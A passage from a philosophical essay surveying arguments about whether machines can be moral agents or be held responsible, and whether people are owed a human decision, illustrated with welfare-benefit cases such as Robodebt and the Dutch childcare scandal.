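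Purves and colleagues also hoped that the argument would not apply to driverless cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that it would, because such cars sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too. That is a problem for an argument meant only for weapons. But if motives matter in war, they may also matter when an office stops a family's income. Purves and colleagues say that a police officer's intentions affect how we judge her actions, even when she is carrying out official duties.

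More strangely, the argument gives us a reason to object to a landmine that can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not to an old-fashioned one that kills whoever treads on it, because only the first selects its victims. Purves and colleagues accept this, but answer that sparing civilians must be weighed against the objection. If the argument does extend to benefits, the objection would apply to a model that can detect the overtime but not to a crude income ceiling.

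*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. Similarly, Centrelink's software had no career to protect and could not have set out to mislead a cabinet committee, as Withnell did. But a system without bad motives can still cause harm, as the Dutch risk model did by using nationality in a discriminatory way. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) objects to comparing machines with flawed soldiers, arguing that even if humans are not ideal, it matters that a machine is insensitive to vulnerability and has no conception of the value of a life.

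It is harder to say why this should matter to the person affected. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally different from being killed by a human combatant. Bad motives clearly can matter. If the official correctly refuses the woman's application but enjoys doing so because he dislikes her accent, he has insulted her, and she would have a grievance if she found out. It is less clear that acting without any motive wrongs someone, since people don't resent a ticket machine for giving the right change without meaning well.

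The sociopathic soldier disturbs us partly because we expect a human being to mind about killing people. A machine that was never capable of minding does not fall short of that expectation in the same way. To extend their argument to machines, Purves and colleagues need to show that people are entitled to a decision-maker who is moved by their interests. Susienka believes something like this about judges and doctors, but the example of the two soldiers does not establish it.

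Purves and colleagues were writing about specialised machines that could not hold a conversation. Their argument applies to any machine that lacks the relevant attitudes, however accurate it is. It would not apply to a machine that had a human mind, though they doubted that anyone could reproduce one in a computer. A current language model can list the considerations for and against a refusal before recommending it, which looks much more like taking something as a reason than anything their machines could do. The dispute is over whether the model has those considerations in mind or only produces the words.

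### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that software cannot be moved by reasons because it feels nothing. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray and threaten just as people do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, since they help determine whom employers hire and whom courts jail, and feel nothing.

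She argues that a moral agent must be responsible for what it does, and so must be able to respond to moral reasons. That requires understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone, which nobody can do without having felt pain and pleasure. Algorithms have felt neither, so she concludes that they are not moral agents. She adds, following David Hume, that it takes feelings as well as beliefs to move someone to act morally.

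Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has no idea what pain feels like. Similarly, a robot programmed to help people with heavy shopping treats someone's aching arms only as an instruction. Véliz does not think an agent needs much experience to respond to such reasons. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is.

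Véliz also describes software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A person with that job might wonder whether it was right, and resign. Taylor and Palmen objected to what their departments were doing, and an averaging program or risk model could not have done so. Current chatbots refuse some harmful requests, so the contrast is less sharp than it was in 2021, although Véliz could say that the refusals are just another result of their training.

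An obvious objection is that behaviour may be enough to make a system a moral agent, if it responds well to moral considerations and changes when people criticise it. In reply, Véliz doubts that software will ever match human moral judgement, because it follows proxies. A program told to avoid making people cry would not let anyone vaccinate a child, and adding an exception for vaccines would not prepare it for the next unforeseen case. She also fears that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame.

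The fear is reasonable, but it does not affect whether a machine is a moral agent. A company might also escape blame by pointing to a guilty employee, but the employee would still be guilty. Her other reply depends on how well machines perform, so it would weaken as they improved. The argument then rests on her claim that moral understanding requires feeling, but Semler denies that it requires consciousness.

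Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Some have high IQs and can report accurately what other people think is wrong, yet they feel no guilt and no sympathy for their victims, and she concludes that they are not full moral agents. Psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, but she holds that this capacity is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient, and that moral emotions may also be needed. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

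However, it is unclear what psychopaths lack. As Purves and colleagues acknowledge, some research suggests that psychopaths recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. If so, a person can know that an act is wrong without having the usual feelings about it, and those feelings motivate people to act on what they know. A machine that felt nothing might then recognise that last year's overtime should not count, without caring whether the woman lost her home. That would partly answer her complaint that nobody looked at her case, but not her complaint that nobody cared.

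Véliz does not rule out moral machines. She thinks robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but only if they became sentient, which might require something like a body. Greater computing power would not be enough. She admits that she cannot prove that today's algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she thinks anyone who believes the algorithms are sentient has to provide the evidence.

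### Who vouches for the output

Suppose the refusal letter states that the woman's average income was above the ceiling. If an official wrote the letter, he has told her this, and she can ask him how he knows. According to Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, software that produces the same sentence has not told her anything.

Some proponents of this view rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who argues that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment. The speaker becomes responsible for defending the claim, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. Someone who says that an object is pure copper must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of leaving, does not understand what they have said. If asserting something means taking responsibility for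 it, and machines cannot be responsible for anything, then machines cannot assert anything and their outputs are not testimony.

Brandom compares a person who says "That is red" with a parrot that has learned to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may be perfectly reliable, and anyone who hears it can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, and that people can rely on them only because someone, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has vouched for the system. The vouching often happens so early that nobody notices it, and users believe they are relying on the machine itself.

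A testimony gap exists when nobody is willing or able to vouch for an output. Dutch officials received a high risk score without an explanation and could not have defended it to the family concerned, but they acted as though someone competent had told them to be suspicious. Sparrow and Flenady see the same problem in war, where soldiers may routinely attack targets listed by a machine. In their view, having people pull the trigger makes this no less troubling.

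Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that machine outputs in themselves give us no reason for belief. A smoke alarm is not responsible for anything, but its noise is still a good reason to think there is a fire. They would reply that the person who trusts the alarm is responsible for trusting it. They also accept that a person of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably over time, without fully understanding how it works. So the woman may have good evidence of her average income, but she still needs someone she can challenge about the figure, who must defend it or withdraw it.

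The argument also assumes, without giving a new reason, that machines cannot be responsible. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge this. They favour an explanation based on bodies and remorse, but they call its details controversial and ask readers only to agree, as most writers on the subject do, that machines are not full moral agents. Which machines the argument covers therefore depends on why a reader agrees. It may cover every possible machine for a reader convinced by Sparrow's earlier paper, but a reader who follows Véliz would exempt a machine that could feel.

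Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured, but could not stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars, however, do stop at red lights. If machines can increasingly act on what they say, the claim that they cannot assert anything depends more on their lack of responsibility.

It may also be unfair to hold the people who vouch for a machine responsible for claims they have no means of defending. If an official has to sign refusals that he cannot check, citing the machine's output may help to excuse him, but it does not justify the refusals. Sparrow and Flenady do not think this problem will ever go away completely, because a community with good grounds for trusting a system may still discover later that it was wrong to trust it.

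## The view that machines could have these features

Véliz's argument depends on the claim that nobody can understand morality without having felt something. Semler disagrees. She imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness, so nothing will ever hurt or please it. Semler names four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have all of them.

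### Four capacities without experience

The robot would still have access consciousness, meaning that the information it takes in is available for memory and reasoning. If it read a payslip, it could use the figures when making a decision, but it would have no experience of reading them.

A moral agent must be able to act for reasons, and on the most common philosophical account this requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not feel like anything. An intention may be no more than a plan. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for Zurich without any sensation of believing it. A teacher who wants a whiteboard marker may feel no longing for it. On a popular view, wanting the marker is being in a state that combines with her beliefs to make her go and find one.

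But these examples all involve conscious people, and a critic could say that only someone who has experiences can have beliefs. Semler answers that the most popular theories of belief don't seem to require experiences. They define a belief by what it represents, the behaviour it makes sense of, or its causes and effects.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Pain looks like the hardest one for an unfeeling robot, but Semler points out that we think about other people's pain without feeling it ourselves. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. She thinks this knowledge would be enough for the robot to work out its obligations.

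Rodogno, a philosopher whose view Semler discusses, sets a stricter standard. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that reports the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can work out a lot about red things, but Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp how colours connect with moods, because that depends on how colours look. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Semler would still require a robot to apply moral concepts to new cases about as flexibly as people do and to distinguish moral rules from conventions, so it could not put evicting a family in the same category as wearing a hat indoors.

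Responding to moral reasons takes three abilities. In the rent case, the robot would have to notice that the overtime belongs to last year, treat that as a reason to leave it out, and be able to change its decision because of it. People sometimes have one of these abilities without another. A man who is bad at reading faces may know that pain matters and still not notice that someone is in pain. Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler agrees that people often do, but argues that they also make good decisions without such a feeling, or against it. If we learned that someone's careful decisions had involved no feelings, we would not conclude that she had ignored moral reasons.

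Semler adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity because someone could respond to reasons by following a rulebook they did not understand. She takes her list of the abilities it involves from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words and work out the answer in a similar case, and none of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

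Semler doubts that the small amount of experience Véliz requires is what gives us moral understanding. Someone who has been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression. We also know that hurting an octopus is wrong, and why, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

She admits that the people in her examples are conscious, that no unconscious being with moral understanding exists, and that her claim is therefore partly speculative. She concludes that anyone who requires consciousness now has to explain why. They might start with the badness of pain, which the robot knows only as information, whereas anyone who has burned a hand knows it from experience. It is hard to say whether experience adds understanding or only makes the same understanding more vivid. If asked why pain is bad, the robot could say that it hurts, and most people can say little more than that.

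The robot would also need a motive for acting morally. It could want other people to do well, and Semler suggests that it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. But she concedes that it would not care about people in the sense of imagining how they feel and being moved by it. If she is right, a machine could one day judge the woman's case, and perhaps be accountable for its decision, without feeling any empathy for her.

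### Wrong acts and blame

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a being may be able to do wrong without being fit to take the blame. If someone forces a man to steal his colleague's dog, taking the dog is still wrong, but we don't blame the man.

Semler thinks that some beings can do wrong but can never fairly be blamed for it. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, and so does Lennie in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without meaning to and only partly understands what he has done. She calls them deontic moral agents, meaning that their acts can be right or wrong, but not responsible moral agents. A lion that kills a gazelle is neither kind of agent, because it has no moral concepts.

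The four capacities help to distinguish acting wrongly from being responsible for it. To act wrongly, a being needs only to act intentionally and have moral concepts. To be responsible, it must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. One might object that we call the child's punch wrong only to teach the child a lesson, in which case no being could act wrongly without being responsible. Semler replies that we also call a psychopath's crimes wrong, even if we know that telling him off won't improve him.

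On this account, Centrelink's averaging program did no more wrong than a patch of ice does when someone slips on it. A more advanced machine might be like Lennie. If it unfairly refused the rent application, and nobody who built or ran it could have foreseen this, the machine would have wronged the woman and nobody would be to blame. So making machines better at morality could create a responsibility gap before it closed one. We handle the same problem in children by having adults supervise them, but a parent can usually see more of what a child does than an office can see of a program handling thousands of files.

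### Companies as a precedent

People already hold states and companies responsible, although these have no feelings. The Australian state, for example, has had to pay for Robodebt even though the minister who launched it has left office. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares organisations with AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively concludes that an AI system could be responsible in the way that a company can.

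Voting can give an organisation a view of its own. Suppose a panel of three reviews the woman's rent application. It must refuse her if the overtime counts as recent income and no hardship exception applies. Anna thinks the overtime counts and no exception applies, so she would refuse. Ben thinks the overtime counts but the exception applies, so he would pay. Carla thinks no exception applies but the overtime doesn't count, so she would pay too. If the panel votes on each question separately, it decides two to one that the overtime counts and two to one that no exception applies. It therefore refuses, although two of its three members would have paid.

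If the woman complains to Ben or Carla, each can truthfully say they thought she should have the money. Her complaint makes more sense against the panel, which can reconsider how it votes. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible in addition to their members. Holding the group responsible may then account for harm for which the members are not fully responsible.

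Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, explains how a company could be morally responsible. A company that dumps chemical waste in a river to save money is responsible only if it controlled the choice, intended to do it and knew it was harmful. It has control if its committees and votes allow it to raise options, compare them and carry one out. Its plans, budgets and policies serve as its beliefs and aims. It knows about harm if its policies define harm and its committees take this into account.

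A machine could have parts that do the same jobs. It could store information about the world, rank its options and use a concept of harm that its makers programmed or that it learned from examples. A thermostat would not qualify, because it only follows a precise rule, and neither would Centrelink's program. A benefits system that qualified in the way a company does would have to take in the woman's objection about the overtime, assess its merits, and change both its decision and its treatment of later applicants. It would probably also have to remain bound by what it had said. A company must honour its contracts when the staff change, but a chatbot that keeps no record of its conversations can apologise for a mistake and then repeat it in the next conversation.

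However, companies are made of people, which limits what we can infer from them about machines. A company responds to criticism because somebody in it reads that criticism. Collins, whom Courtenage discusses, thinks a company can be responsible only because its members can be aware that they are about to do wrong. Semler notices the same difficulty and avoids basing her argument on companies. The example of companies shows at most that a responsible agent need not itself be conscious, and leaves open whether an agent with no conscious members could be responsible.

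List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to take over liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first condition is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement plausibly fills the gap in responsibility only if there is already a separate case for holding the group responsible.

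### Values that someone else designed

Courtenage agrees with List that a machine's lack of consciousness does not settle the matter, but he thinks that most machines would have an excuse. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that his neighbour can only act in ways that harm a third person. The neighbour may still be to blame, because he might have wanted to act in one of those ways anyway. But if the man tampers with his neighbour's mind so that the neighbour cannot conceive of doing anything else, the neighbour is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls the most thorough version of this "covert nonconstraining control", in which the victims do exactly what they want but someone else has chosen what they want.

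According to Courtenage, a machine lacks the freedom that responsibility requires because its makers determine what it will pursue and how. Founders design companies too, and a university whose charter commits it to education cannot take up gold mining. But a company makes its choices through its human members, which Courtenage thinks allows it to overcome the influence of its design. If so, the freedom that makes a company responsible comes from its people, and a machine has no such source.

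Human beings did not choose their starting values either. Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020) collects several replies of this kind to an earlier version of the objection. Parents give a child its genes and much of its education, so if being shaped by others excused machines, it would seem to excuse people as well. Large programs also have many authors, reuse old components and may change as they learn, so their behaviour may not reflect anyone's clear intention. Courtenage concedes that a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible if its makers' design were abstract enough.

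The comparison with upbringing depends on why manipulation excuses people. It may excuse them because someone else chose their values for his own purposes. In that case, a product built to serve its maker has an excuse that most children lack. Or it may excuse them because they never had a chance to examine those values and reject them. In that case, a machine that could examine and reject its values would be responsible, whoever built it. The case of the neighbour fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

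A machine's makers may be to blame for what it does even if the machine itself is excused. We normally blame a manipulator for what he makes his victim do, and a woman whose application failed because of a company's design choices could complain to the company. This reasoning works less well for systems that learn from data, because training may produce a tendency that nobody intended, and then there is no manipulator to blame.

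### Blame without remorse

Bernáth (2021) is less willing than Courtenage to leave consciousness out of an account of responsibility. In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, he says that an agent is responsible only if others could, in principle, appropriately blame it. He thinks blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel something, such as guilt or shame, and an unconscious machine cannot feel anything. He asks us to imagine blaming a woman who agrees that she acted badly and promises to do better, but says she feels nothing. We would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since an explanation would have been enough. If she had done something evil, we would still want her to feel worse.

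The rent applicant might be satisfied with such an official. The official would have admitted the mistake and explained it, and if his promise was reliable, the next applicant would be safe from it. So answerability may be possible without feeling, even if blame in Bernáth's sense is not. Dutch parents who lost their homes might want more. Semler concedes that praise meant to make someone happy would be wasted on an unconscious agent, though she thinks the agent could still deserve it. She also accepts that her argument will not persuade philosophers who explain responsibility through emotions. Courtenage answers that we already punish companies, which feel nothing, by boycotting them. A boycott turns our anger into something a company can react to.

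Bernáth mainly argues against a different argument for responsible machines, which he finds in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett and calls the Extension Argument. According to this argument, science has found no difference between people and highly developed machines that matters to responsibility, because conscious feelings as such do not cause anything we do. We should therefore hold people or machines responsible when doing so has good results, as it might with machines. If it is useful overall to hold a certain kind of being responsible, then beings of that kind are responsible. The argument concludes that an unconscious machine could be responsible.

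Bernáth objects that this argument uses science to dismiss the widely shared moral conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility, then relies on more disputed moral convictions. He also doubts that science has shown that feelings cause nothing. The argument's last step seems especially weak. Whether an official was responsible for a refusal depends on what happened when he made it or before, not on the effects of blaming him. Blaming a clerk who did nothing wrong might have very good effects on the rest of the office.

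These criticisms do not weaken Semler's later argument, which does not rely on good results. She thinks that feelings often guide people's moral decisions but that something else could guide a machine's. Bernáth's point about blame does apply to her argument, because her unconscious robot could accept every criticism without ever being sorry.

### Deciding where machines belong

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking what a moral agent is and whether a machine could be one. People in that debate often use the same words for different things, and their disagreements give little guidance to anyone deciding what to do with a machine. Behdadi and Munthe would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do and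 the effects on how people live together. It could also change over time, as our expectations of a child do.

Accountability involves separate practices, and a machine might be fit for some but not others. A benefits office might let software explain a refusal and correct its own arithmetic, but require a named official to take the blame for a bad decision. The office could do this without settling any questions about consciousness.

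Behdadi and Munthe also think that if we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, it is better to treat it as one by mistake than to exclude it wrongly. This is reasonable if the mistake would do little harm, but Véliz worries that designers will hide behind their algorithms. That is a reason to be slow to let machines take the blame, even if we let them give explanations.

To decide whether blaming a machine is worthwhile, we still need to know whether it can respond to blame, which depends partly on what the machine is. Behdadi and Munthe raise a related problem, which they leave unsolved, about where to draw the boundary. A rule strict enough to keep every machine out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include all of those people may let in some machines.

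### Machines that exist now

In her January 2025 thesis, Semler examines large language models, which generate text, and reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and reward. She concludes that they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence, so they are not even in Lennie's position. Newer systems would need a fresh assessment. She also thinks that a machine could meet all her conditions for moral agency and still be the wrong agent for some decisions.

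Some researchers hope only to build machines that behave as if they were moral agents. Semler calls these "moral agents*", with an asterisk to distinguish them from real moral agents. Johansson, whose work Behdadi and Munthe discuss, would treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of a moral agent as if it were one. We rely on such signs with people, but we also know that other people are built much like us. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who had reasons and felt remorse, so it may produce the signs without the capacities behind them. A fluent explanation of why a refusal was unfair is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from an official, and a high score on a test of moral judgement raises the same doubt. The woman could learn more by changing one detail, such as the month she earned the overtime, and checking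 whether the decision and the explanation change with it.

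## The view that some decisions are owed from a human

Suppose the software in the rent office passes the test of changing one detail. It detects that the overtime belongs to last year, gives that fact sensible weight and makes no more mistakes than a good official. Some philosophers and lawyers think the woman could still fairly object that a machine had decided, because people are entitled to have a human make certain decisions about them. They disagree about why people have this entitlement, and therefore about which decisions it covers.

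### Bearing the weight of a correct decision

Susienka bases her argument on recognition respect, an idea she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Recognition respect means treating someone as a person whose standing counts, whatever their merits. A judge may think very little of a burglar and still owe him this respect. To show it, the judge must personally endorse the sentence, knowing what it will do to the burglar, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. If software works out the sentence and a clerk reads it aloud, nobody has borne that weight. Susienka concludes that even a correct decision made this way can be an injustice in itself.

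She applies the argument to people, such as doctors, whose role already gives them duties to the person affected. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She would let public debate settle which ones, though she expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships.

Susienka argues that a court that sent every defendant to the same machine would treat them alike without recognising any of them, even though one might say it was treating them all as equals. But people sometimes show respect by choosing not to learn about someone. Many universities hide candidates' names from examiners, and few candidates feel slighted that the examiner doesn't know how much a pass would mean to them. Susienka needs to explain why sentencing is different. Perhaps the difference is that a sentence does something to a person, whereas a mark only assesses a piece of work.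 The rent refusal is somewhere in between, because it applies a fixed ceiling but the woman may lose her home as a result.

The argument also counts against a good deal of human decision-making. A magistrate who gets through forty cases in a morning cannot bear much weight in any of them, so the defendants have the same complaint against him as they would against a machine. Susienka is really defending a right to a certain kind of attention, and an appeal court would find it hard to check whether a defendant had received it.

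Susienka also thinks that handing over decisions harms the people who used to make them. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A judge applying a law to a particular person keeps facing that question, but someone who passes on a machine's output may stop asking it. Susienka adds, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, that citizens stop feeling responsible for their society if their judgement no longer seems to matter.

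The Dutch scandal supports this only in part. Palmen questioned what her department was doing, but her colleagues went on applying a harsh rule to families for years. And even if judges lose their skills when they stop judging, it isn't clear that this gives any defendant grounds for complaint. Surgeons need practice too, but that doesn't give a patient the right to have a trainee operate on her.

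Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option. She does not want to prevent people from choosing an AI judge, and notes that someone might prefer one after a history of biased treatment by the courts. Allowing that choice fits her argument about respect, because people can often waive what others owe them. It fits less well with her argument about skills, because judges would get out of practice even if defendants had agreed.

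### When moral agency is not enough

A critic could say that Susienka makes the case too easy by assuming that AI systems cannot take moral responsibility. Semler does not assume this, because she thinks a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she supposes that developers have built such a machine and asks whether we should ever prefer a human for the job. She rejects the view that we never have reason to prefer the human, which she calls Indifference.

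Semler contrasts two cases in her thesis. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to move a customer called Mel up the queue so she can get home to her sick cat. In the second, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks a machine as competent as a person in both jobs would do perfectly well as the mechanic but not as the commander.

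She attributes this to two morally important differences between people and unconscious machines: moral status and feeling. Many philosophers believe that only a conscious being can have interests or rights of its own. If so, Eleanor could not wrong the machine, even by destroying it, although it could wrong her. The machine would know that betrayal hurts and would count this as a reason against breaking a promise, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy.

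Semler argues that these differences limit the relationships we can have with machines. A father may confiscate his daughter's phone but she may not confiscate his, and this inequality shapes their relationship. Eleanor and a machine would be far more unequal, because it would owe her a great deal and she would owe it nothing. Some relationships also require feelings on both sides. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, Ernie does not have the relationship he thinks he has, however well Bert acts the part. Semler likewise thinks that people who fall in love with Replika, a companion chatbot, have genuine feelings but not a genuine relationship. She also thinks a military unit depends on a shared feeling of being in it together, which a machine could not have.

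The same differences affect what we can do when something goes wrong. After an oil spill, a company can pay compensation and change its safety procedures, but people also want someone to feel bad about what happened. Neither a company nor a machine could do that. Semler adds that since nobody could harm the machine, we would be free to punish it for things it had not done, if that got better results. It is hard to see such punishment as holding anyone to account.

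Semler does not conclude that people should make every moral decision. A machine might be fine for a single medical screening but not for long-term treatment, in which a patient may want a doctor who feels how serious their situation is. Semler is open to the idea that this depends partly on the patient. She is stricter about today's systems, which she does not regard as moral agents. She argues that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even when their outputs are reliable and accurate, because what should be a moral action then becomes mere behaviour.

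Semler's argument may not help the woman with the overtime much. A single refusal letter is more like the mechanic's queue than the commander's order, because she needs someone to consider her claim properly, not a relationship with whoever does it. If a machine really could consider it, Semler's reasons for preferring an official would be weak, at least until the woman lost her home and wanted somebody to feel the consequences. Susienka would probably be more reluctant to let the machine decide.

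Some people see any preference for human decision-makers as prejudice in favour of our own species. After all, we would not let a defendant reject a competent judge because of the judge's race. Semler replies that she prefers humans in some roles because of what they can feel and suffer, not because they are human. A conscious alien or a conscious machine could presumably qualify for those roles too.

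To be consistent, though, Semler would have to apply the same standard to people. Some psychopaths feel no guilt, and courts do not test jurors for remorse. If felt guilt matters as much as she suggests, we have some reason to keep these psychopaths off juries too. She could accept this, or reply that a psychopath at least has the moral status that a machine lacks.

The charge is harder for Susienka to answer. She says that even if an AI system could bear the moral weight, we should ask whether to give that responsibility to something outside the obligations people have to one another. But people often acquire such obligations just by taking a job. A judge from another city has duties to the defendant as soon as she takes the case, and Susienka does not explain why a machine that could bear the weight could not acquire duties in the same way.

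### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human juries by arguing that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts on weak evidence helps to maintain a system that could one day convict her on weak evidence. They think this gives her a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes the verdict a form of self-rule, since the people who impose it live under the same law. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants. They don't claim that role-reversibility is why juries began, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them.

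Semler uses a version of this argument to explain why machines should not serve on juries. Her point about moral status suggests that even if robots could be put on trial too, a robot juror would not be in the same position as the defendant unless it had interests that prison could damage.

It is also unclear how realistic the reversal has to be. A benefits official with a secure job will probably never apply for help with rent, and most judges will never stand trial. If role-reversibility requires a serious chance of changing places, it rules out many of the people who decide such cases now, but if a bare possibility is enough, that possibility may do little to make them careful.

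A society might get the benefits of role-reversibility in another way, by letting citizens vote on the rules a machine judge applies and how much evidence it requires. Knowing that the machine might one day judge them, citizens would have the same reason as a juror to avoid harsh rules. But they would be voting on cases in general, and nobody subject to the same law would consider the particular defendant.

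Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The second claim is plausible for machines that only follow instructions set in advance. If programmers told a machine to shorten every twentieth defendant's sentence, they would have created a lottery, and if they gave it a list of circumstances that deserved leniency, they would only have written a milder rule. But Semler thinks a machine could respond to moral reasons that nobody had listed in advance, and such a machine might find a reason for leniency in a particular defendant's life. It is less clear whether that would count as mercy if the machine felt no compassion.

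### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues against a general right to a human decision, although Susienka names him as an advocate of one and the article's title might give that impression. Huq examines four possible justifications, which concern accuracy, the individual's wish to take part and give reasons, defects in how machines decide, and effects on society as a whole. He finds none of them sufficient. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads his argument the same way, as a call for better decisions whether people or machines make them.

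Huq doubts that a human decision-maker is always better for people's dignity. In a busy welfare office, an applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. He also suspects that the wish for a human to decide may come from what we are used to, and that our children may not find a machine's decision insensitive.

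He also does not think that the hope of mercy can support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. This seems too quick, since a prisoner may have no right to a pardon but still have a right to have his petition read by someone who can grant one. The same could be true of people who face a machine's decision.

The most persuasive example on the other side is the case of Catherine Taylor, who was refused housing assistance in Arkansas after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that the case is troubling but warns against designing a whole system around it. A reviewer who corrects some mistakes may introduce others, so we need to know what happens to everyone, not only to Taylor.

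He supports this with evidence from American courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites research in which probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate overall.

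Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the rent office's software refuses 1,000 applications, 40 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals to an official. He corrects 30 of the 40 mistakes. But out of sympathy he also pays 48 of the 960 applicants who don't qualify, which leaves the office with 58 errors instead of 40.

Even so, the appeals may have been worthwhile. Thirty people who might have lost their homes now have the help they were entitled to, but the office also made 48 payments it should not have made. If a wrong refusal is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrong payment, the appeals did more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running them. So a higher total number of errors does not settle whether people should have a right to appeal to a human. It also matters who appeals. In a later Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*,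 Huq imagines a case where most of the parents who challenge their children's low grades are wealthy, and they persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correct.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 in every 100 people with a score of 30 per cent go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to also include due process, privacy and equal treatment. People could enforce the right in court, and he thinks reviewers should examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual complaints.

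This would have been a good remedy for Robodebt, because a successful challenge to the averaging formula could have protected everyone, not only the person who appealed. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because even a perfectly calibrated risk model would have sent their files to officials who applied the same harsh rule. The woman with the overtime could also lose under well-calibrated software, because it might be accurate for applicants in general without taking into account when she had earned the money.

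Huq also sets limits that bring him closer to Susienka than his conclusion suggests. He thinks machines should not make decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgements, or decide anything for which there is no good measure to predict. Unlike Susienka's limits, his might shrink if machines became better at moral judgement, because they come from what predictive tools could do when he wrote.

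Solove and Matsumi (2024) give less weight to arguments from human error. They say that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what is easy to quantify and neglect the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A program might predict very accurately whether an applicant's income will exceed the ceiling when the office ought to be asking whether she can afford her rent. Its low error rate would then measure its performance on the wrong question. But Solove and Matsumi also acknowledge that people often review algorithms' output badly, so adding an official to the program may not help much.

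Susienka asks what would be missing if the machine were just as accurate as a human, so a difference in error rates does not refute her. But where the machine is more accurate, the right she defends might lead to more mistakes. If judges wrongly jailed 60 in every 1,000 defendants and a machine wrongly jailed 40, using judges would put 20 more people in jail by mistake, and many defendants would surely choose the machine. Susienka admits that such trade-offs exist but does not say how many mistakes recognition is worth.

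### How people react to machine judges

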